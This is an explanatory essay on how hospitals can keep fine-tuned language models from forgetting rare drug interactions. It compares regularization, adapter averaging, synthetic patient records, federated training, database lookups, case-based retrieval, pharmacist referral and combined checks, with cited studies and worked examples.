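If the probability a model assigns to an interaction falls from 88% to 27%, the divergence is about 0.8 nats. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a penalty on this divergence with replay. With a light penalty, the models learned the new task as well as with ordinary LoRA and forgot less than a seventh as much. Too strong a penalty prevented almost all new learning. The penalty directly protects a drug pair only if the pair appears in the examples developers use to compute it.

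LoRA is an unreliable safeguard by itself. In the Brazilian experiment, it learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, while Prashant and colleagues found that it forgot somewhat less. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* suggests that LoRA can add strong new directions to the weight tables, nearly at right angles to the existing ones, that interfere with unrelated tasks. But the hospital can reduce a LoRA add-on's strength or remove it.

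Turning down the add-on is a form of averaging. If W is the original table and W + BA is the adapted one, their average is W + ½BA, which is the adapted model with the add-on at half strength. In the earlier example, the score for "Yes" on methotrexate with trimethoprim fell from 2 to −1. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, the half-strength model would give 0.5, a probability of 62%, and the alert would return. In practice the relationship is not that simple, and averaging also weakens what the model learned from the hospital's data.

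In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried averaging two versions of the same Llama model. One was trained partly on notes from the University of Florida's health system, and the other was a general version that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Following instructions | Medical tests |
|---|---|---|
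| Clinical model | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| General model | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Combination weighted 70% towards the general model | 51.7% | 69.7% |

The combination recovered nearly all of the general model's ability to follow instructions. Making nine such combinations took 40 minutes on one processor, so a hospital could easily make several, run its audit on each, and choose among them.

Prashant and colleagues got the opposite result. Averaging old and new weights left their two models 15.7 and 20.2 points worse on general tests, a much larger loss than with ordinary fine-tuning. They chose the settings for each method by accuracy on the new task, which may have favoured combinations that included a very heavily trained model. Neither study tested rare facts.

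### Artificial patient records

If the records contain no patient on a certain drug, developers can invent some. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, did this with a method called GenRxR. For each type of medicine, they repeatedly drew three random patients who had never received it and gave their records to GPT-4o. They also listed the diagnoses, procedures and other medicines most closely associated with it in the real data, as measured by

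relative risk = (share of admissions with the medicine that include the item) / (share of admissions without the medicine that include it).

GPT-4o picked the patient for whom the medicine was most plausible and rewrote that patient's record as if a doctor had prescribed it. Kang and colleagues made 30 of these counterfactual records for each type of medicine. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights first to imitate GPT-4o's summaries of patient records, then on the real and artificial records together to predict which medicines a patient would receive.

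On MIMIC-III, the older set of Boston hospital records, GenRxR reached an F1 score of 20.6% for the rarest quarter of medicine types, compared with 15.8% for the best competing method. Without the summaries or the counterfactual records, the same Llama model scored 15.4%. Summaries alone raised this to 19.1%, and counterfactual records alone raised it to 18.2%. Scores varied by one or two points between runs, so the extra 1.5 points from adding counterfactual records to the summaries could be due to chance. Predictions for common medicines did not get worse.

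Kang and colleagues also asked a licensed expert to tell 50 real records from 50 artificial ones. The expert was right 45% of the time, no better than guessing. The artificial records therefore look realistic, but a model can still learn false patterns from them. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4o for a record that included an ordinary non-opioid painkiller, and it added an abnormal fetal heart rate, an induced labour and a caesarean section to explain the prescription. A model trained on many such records could learn to link the painkiller with fetal distress.

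The relative risks are also unreliable for the rarest medicines. If only two patients received a medicine and one of them had gout, which affects 1% of other patients, the relative risk is 50% / 1% = 50. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tell GPT-4o to ignore irrelevant items.

GenRxR is trained to predict the medicines in a patient's record, so developers would have to change it before using it for an interaction checker. An artificial patient on methotrexate and trimethoprim would train the model to predict that doctors prescribe the two together. Of the drug pairs that GenRxR recommended, 8.3% were known to interact, the same share as in the real prescriptions. A checker's "alert" labels should come from a reference source, and a pharmacist should review at least a sample of the cases.

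### Training across hospitals without pooling records

In federated learning, each hospital trains its own copy of a model and shares only the updated weights, so no records leave the hospital. A coordinator averages the copies, usually counting larger hospitals' copies more heavily, and sends the result back for another round of training.

Suppose 20 hospitals like the invented one take part. Together they can expect 12 cases of the pair that occurs in 1 of 50,000 admissions, while each alone can expect 0.6. But about 11 of the 20 will have no case, and local training at those hospitals may push the score for "Yes" down. If the score falls from 2 to −1 in 11 copies of the model and stays at 2 in the other nine, a simple average gives 0.35, or a probability of 59%, which is only just enough to keep the alert.

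Cooperation helps much less when every hospital prevents the same orders. If pharmacists stop nine out of ten and the records omit those orders, the 20 hospitals can expect a total of 1.2 cases, with a 30% chance of having none at all. Hospitals that handle the drug pair differently may also give the same order opposite labels. Sharing the changed weights also carries some privacy risk, because they can reveal information about patients.

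Constructed cases don't describe real patients, so hospitals can share them more easily than model weights. If one hospital finds that its model no longer recognizes an interaction between two drugs, the others could test their models on the same case the next day.

### Following an order through a database lookup

A database lookup doesn't lose rare pairs, but several steps have to work before it produces an alert. For example, the 72-year-old woman in the earlier test case gets weekly methotrexate from an outside clinic, and a hospital doctor orders "Bactrim" for her urinary infection.

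1. **Find her drugs.** The software collects everything she takes. The hospital's own list may omit the methotrexate, leaving only "MTX Mon" in a nurse's note. A language model can extract drug names from notes, but it must not mistake a drug she stopped last year for a current one.
2. **Match the names.** "Bactrim" has to become trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. "MTX" usually means methotrexate, but people have confused it with mitoxantrone, another cancer drug. If the software discards names it cannot match, nobody will know that a drug went unchecked.
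3. **Look up the pairs.** If she takes 12 other drugs with one ingredient each, the two new ingredients form 24 pairs with them. The software also has to consider drugs she stopped recently, since brivudine, for example, remains dangerous for weeks.
4. **Rank the alerts.** The methotrexate warning has to appear above minor ones, and the hospital must not have switched it off.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the software finds each of the two drugs 97% of the time and matches each name 99% of the time, the pair is in the database 98% of the time, and the alert reaches the doctor 95% of the time. If these steps fail independently, the chance of a warning is

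0.97² × 0.99² × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 86%.

These percentages are invented, but the hospitals in Co and colleagues' study also missed interactions that were in their database. The screen should therefore show the doctor when the software could not check a drug, because otherwise a failed lookup looks the same as a safe order.

### Interactions the database lacks

Even a perfect database lookup misses interactions that nobody has entered. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used language software to search 160,321 scientific articles published between 1962 and 2023 for severe reactions to drug combinations. They found 111 candidate interactions and checked them against the records of more than 3.4 million patients. The records confirmed nine severe interactions that were missing from the DrugBank database, even though journals had already reported them.

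One of the nine was methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, a combination that may dangerously slow breathing. Another was the cancer drug ibrutinib with the heart drug amiodarone, which together may increase the risk of an irregular heartbeat. Patients who took such combinations were over 90% more likely to have the reaction than those who took only one of the drugs. People who need both drugs may be sicker to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

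Nine omissions are few compared with the 1.3 million interactions in DrugBank, but the search covered only drugs processed by at least one of five liver enzymes. It would not have covered a pair like methotrexate and trimethoprim, whose danger does not depend on those enzymes. Commercial databases may also have different gaps from DrugBank's.

A general language model may have been trained on journal articles that reported rare drug interactions, so it could flag a pair that the hospital's database lacks. If fine-tuning removes that knowledge, a database lookup cannot replace it. Forgetting is therefore riskiest for interactions that appear in the medical literature but not in the database.

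### Reasoning from similar interactions

A database lookup returns nothing for an unlisted drug pair, even if the database contains a very similar one. *Case-Based Reasoning Enhances the Predictive Power of LLMs in Drug-Drug Interaction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CBR-DDI that gives a language model similar pairs to reason from. Its "cases" are known interactions from existing databases, not patients. Each includes a description of the two drugs, their known biological links and an explanation of why they interact.

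For a new pair, the system scores every stored case by

λ × similarity of the descriptions + (1 − λ) × similarity of the biological links,

where λ is between 0 and 1. It typically adds the five best matches to the language model's instructions. A separate neural network, trained on a map of links between drugs, genes and diseases, narrows the possible answers to between three and ten.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the system could pick the correct one of 86 interaction types when one or both drugs had no interactions in the training data.

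| Method | One new drug | Two new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| A neural network of the same kind alone | 68.1% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with CBR-DDI | 71.4% | 47.4% |
| The same, without similar cases | 68.3% | 46.0% |

The neural network seems to account for most of the improvement over Llama alone, with the retrieved cases adding 1 to 3 points. The test also covered only how two drugs interact, not whether they do, so it cannot show how many false alarms CBR-DDI would cause.

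The explanations may be wrong even when they sound convincing. In one stored case, the explanation is that cytarabine, a cancer drug, probably binds a certain liver enzyme because it resembles glucosamine, a joint supplement. But the body breaks down cytarabine mainly with a different enzyme. A pharmacist would need to check such explanations before doctors relied on them.

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to use the information it retrieves. In the Brazilian study, the general model judged statements about the treatment guidelines correctly 90.0% of the time when it had access to the relevant passages. After training on material from the guidelines, its accuracy with the same passages fell to 73.9%. The researchers suspect that the trained model partly overrode the passages. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts raised accuracy to 95.3%. A hospital should therefore show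 doctors database alerts about severe interactions directly, rather than let a fine-tuned model filter them.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A checker can also send orders to a pharmacist when it is unsure, but this works only if it is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They gave language models the findings recorded for real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses.

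For diseases that affect at least 1 in 100,000 people, most of the eight small models put the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases. For rarer diseases, none exceeded 4.6%. The drop is smaller, between twofold and sixfold, if every disease counts equally regardless of how many patients had it. Larger models did better, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scoring 49.5% on the more common diseases and 22.4% on the rarest.

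Suppose a hospital wants to accept the model's first answer in the 10% of cases where it is most confident and refer the rest. If the model is right in a fraction p of all cases and the hospital accepts a fraction c, the accuracy of the accepted answers cannot exceed

p / c.

With p at 4.6% and c at 10%, the ceiling is 46%. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 46 right, so at least 54 of the 100 accepted answers must be wrong, even if its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Better calibration cannot raise this ceiling because it adds no correct answers.

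For more accurate systems, the best measure of confidence depends on the decision. Jiang and colleagues write the score of answer d for patient x as

s(d, x) = b(x) + r(d, x),

where b is a part that all answers for that patient share and r is specific to the answer. Subtracting the second-best score from the best removes b. In Exomiser, a program that ranks genes from a patient's findings, the 10% of rare-disease cases with the largest gap were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% for all of them. The top score alone gave no usable threshold.

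But b can indicate whether the list contains any right answer. In a test where a program searched for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, the gap was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was right, but it was the worst of three measures at showing whether there was any relevant abstract to find.

A "Yes" or "No" checker has a related limitation because its probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If an unfamiliar drug name lowered both scores equally, the probability would not change. If a hospital referred every drug pair with a 10% to 50% probability of interacting, it could catch methotrexate with trimethoprim when the model's probability had fallen to 27%. It would miss the pair if the model had become confident that the drugs were safe and gave a probability of 2%.

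Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that confidence estimates are least reliable on the rare cases where people need them most, and that clinicians have little attention to spare. A hospital could refer orders to clinicians based on rarity rather than the model's confidence, for example whenever one of the drugs is missing from the fine-tuning data. Zhu warns that the model will not necessarily get an unusual case wrong, so many of these referrals would be unnecessary.

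Orders that a model does not flag also need care. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system. The clinicians seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, and doctors might interpret a missing interaction alert the same way.

### Pharmacists working with a language model

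Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested how much a model helps the person doing the check. They wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties, with 91 prescribing errors adapted from hospital reports in Singapore. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem and proposed a suitable, safe action.

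Pharmacists alone found 46% of the errors, the model alone found 51%, and pharmacists using the model found 61%. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Among errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and pharmacists using the model found 66%, about 1.5 times as many as pharmacists alone. The cases covered many kinds of error besides interactions, and the paper includes no results for rare drug pairs.

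The model's advice did not always help, and the pharmacists' accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43% when they had it. Ong and colleagues point out that recommended doses differ between countries and institutions, and the model had not learned the local ones. Access to the hospital's drug guides improved four of the five models they tested, but not Claude.

Even a correct alert can't prevent harm if the doctor dismisses it. Ong and colleagues cite override rates of up to 95%, consistent with the figures given earlier. They also cite a review of 68 trials in which rule-based support improved prescribing by only 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.2).

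A checker with lower recall can prevent more harm if doctors act on a larger share of its correct alerts. In a hypothetical example, a checker that flags 95% of dangerous orders stops 47.5% of them if doctors act on half of its correct alerts. One that flags 80% stops 60% if doctors act on three quarters. Hospitals could interrupt doctors only for the most severe interactions and send alerts about the rest to a pharmacist.

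### When two checks miss the same orders

Suppose a model misses 20% of severe interactions and a database lookup misses 5%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(lookup misses) × P(model misses, given that the lookup missed).

The second factor equals 20% only if the model does as well on the orders the lookup misses as on the others. If the model misses all of those orders too, 5% of severe interactions get past both checks and the model adds no protection.

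The true figure is probably in between, because obscure interactions are harder for both to catch. In this invented example, one dangerous order in ten involves an obscure drug pair, and the misses are independent within each group.

| | Share of dangerous orders | Model misses | Lookup misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known pairs | 90% | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Obscure pairs | 10% | 65% | 41% | 26.7% |
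| All | 100% | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |

The overall miss rates are still 20% and 5%, but almost three times as many orders get past both checks as you would expect from multiplying the two rates. Nearly all of these orders involve obscure drug pairs.

The two checks may also rely on the same faulty information. If the medication list omits one of the interacting drugs in 3% of dangerous orders, and both checks read only that list, both will miss at least that 3%. A developer who labels the training data with the hospital's interaction database can train the model to miss the interactions that the database omits.

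A pharmacist is a useful extra check but not an independent one. In Singapore, the pharmacists and the model had miss rates of 54% and 49%. If they had missed errors independently, at least one of them would have found about 74% of the errors (1 − 0.54 × 0.49). Pharmacists working with the model found 61%. They may have missed the same errors as the model or rejected some of its correct advice, but with only six pharmacists, chance could also explain the difference.

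If the hospital raises an alert when either check flags an interaction, recall is highest, but staff get the false alarms from both. If it requires both checks to flag the interaction, there are fewer false alarms, but recall drops to 76% if the checks' misses are independent (0.80 × 0.95).

A hospital can measure how often both checks miss the same case by running them on the same constructed cases. If the checks miss cases independently at these rates, about 9 of 900 dangerous cases would get past both, or 1%. If evaluators find 25, the combined miss rate is 2.8%. Evaluators should take some of the drug pairs from journals or another country's database, because a test drawn only from the hospital's own database cannot include interactions missing from it.
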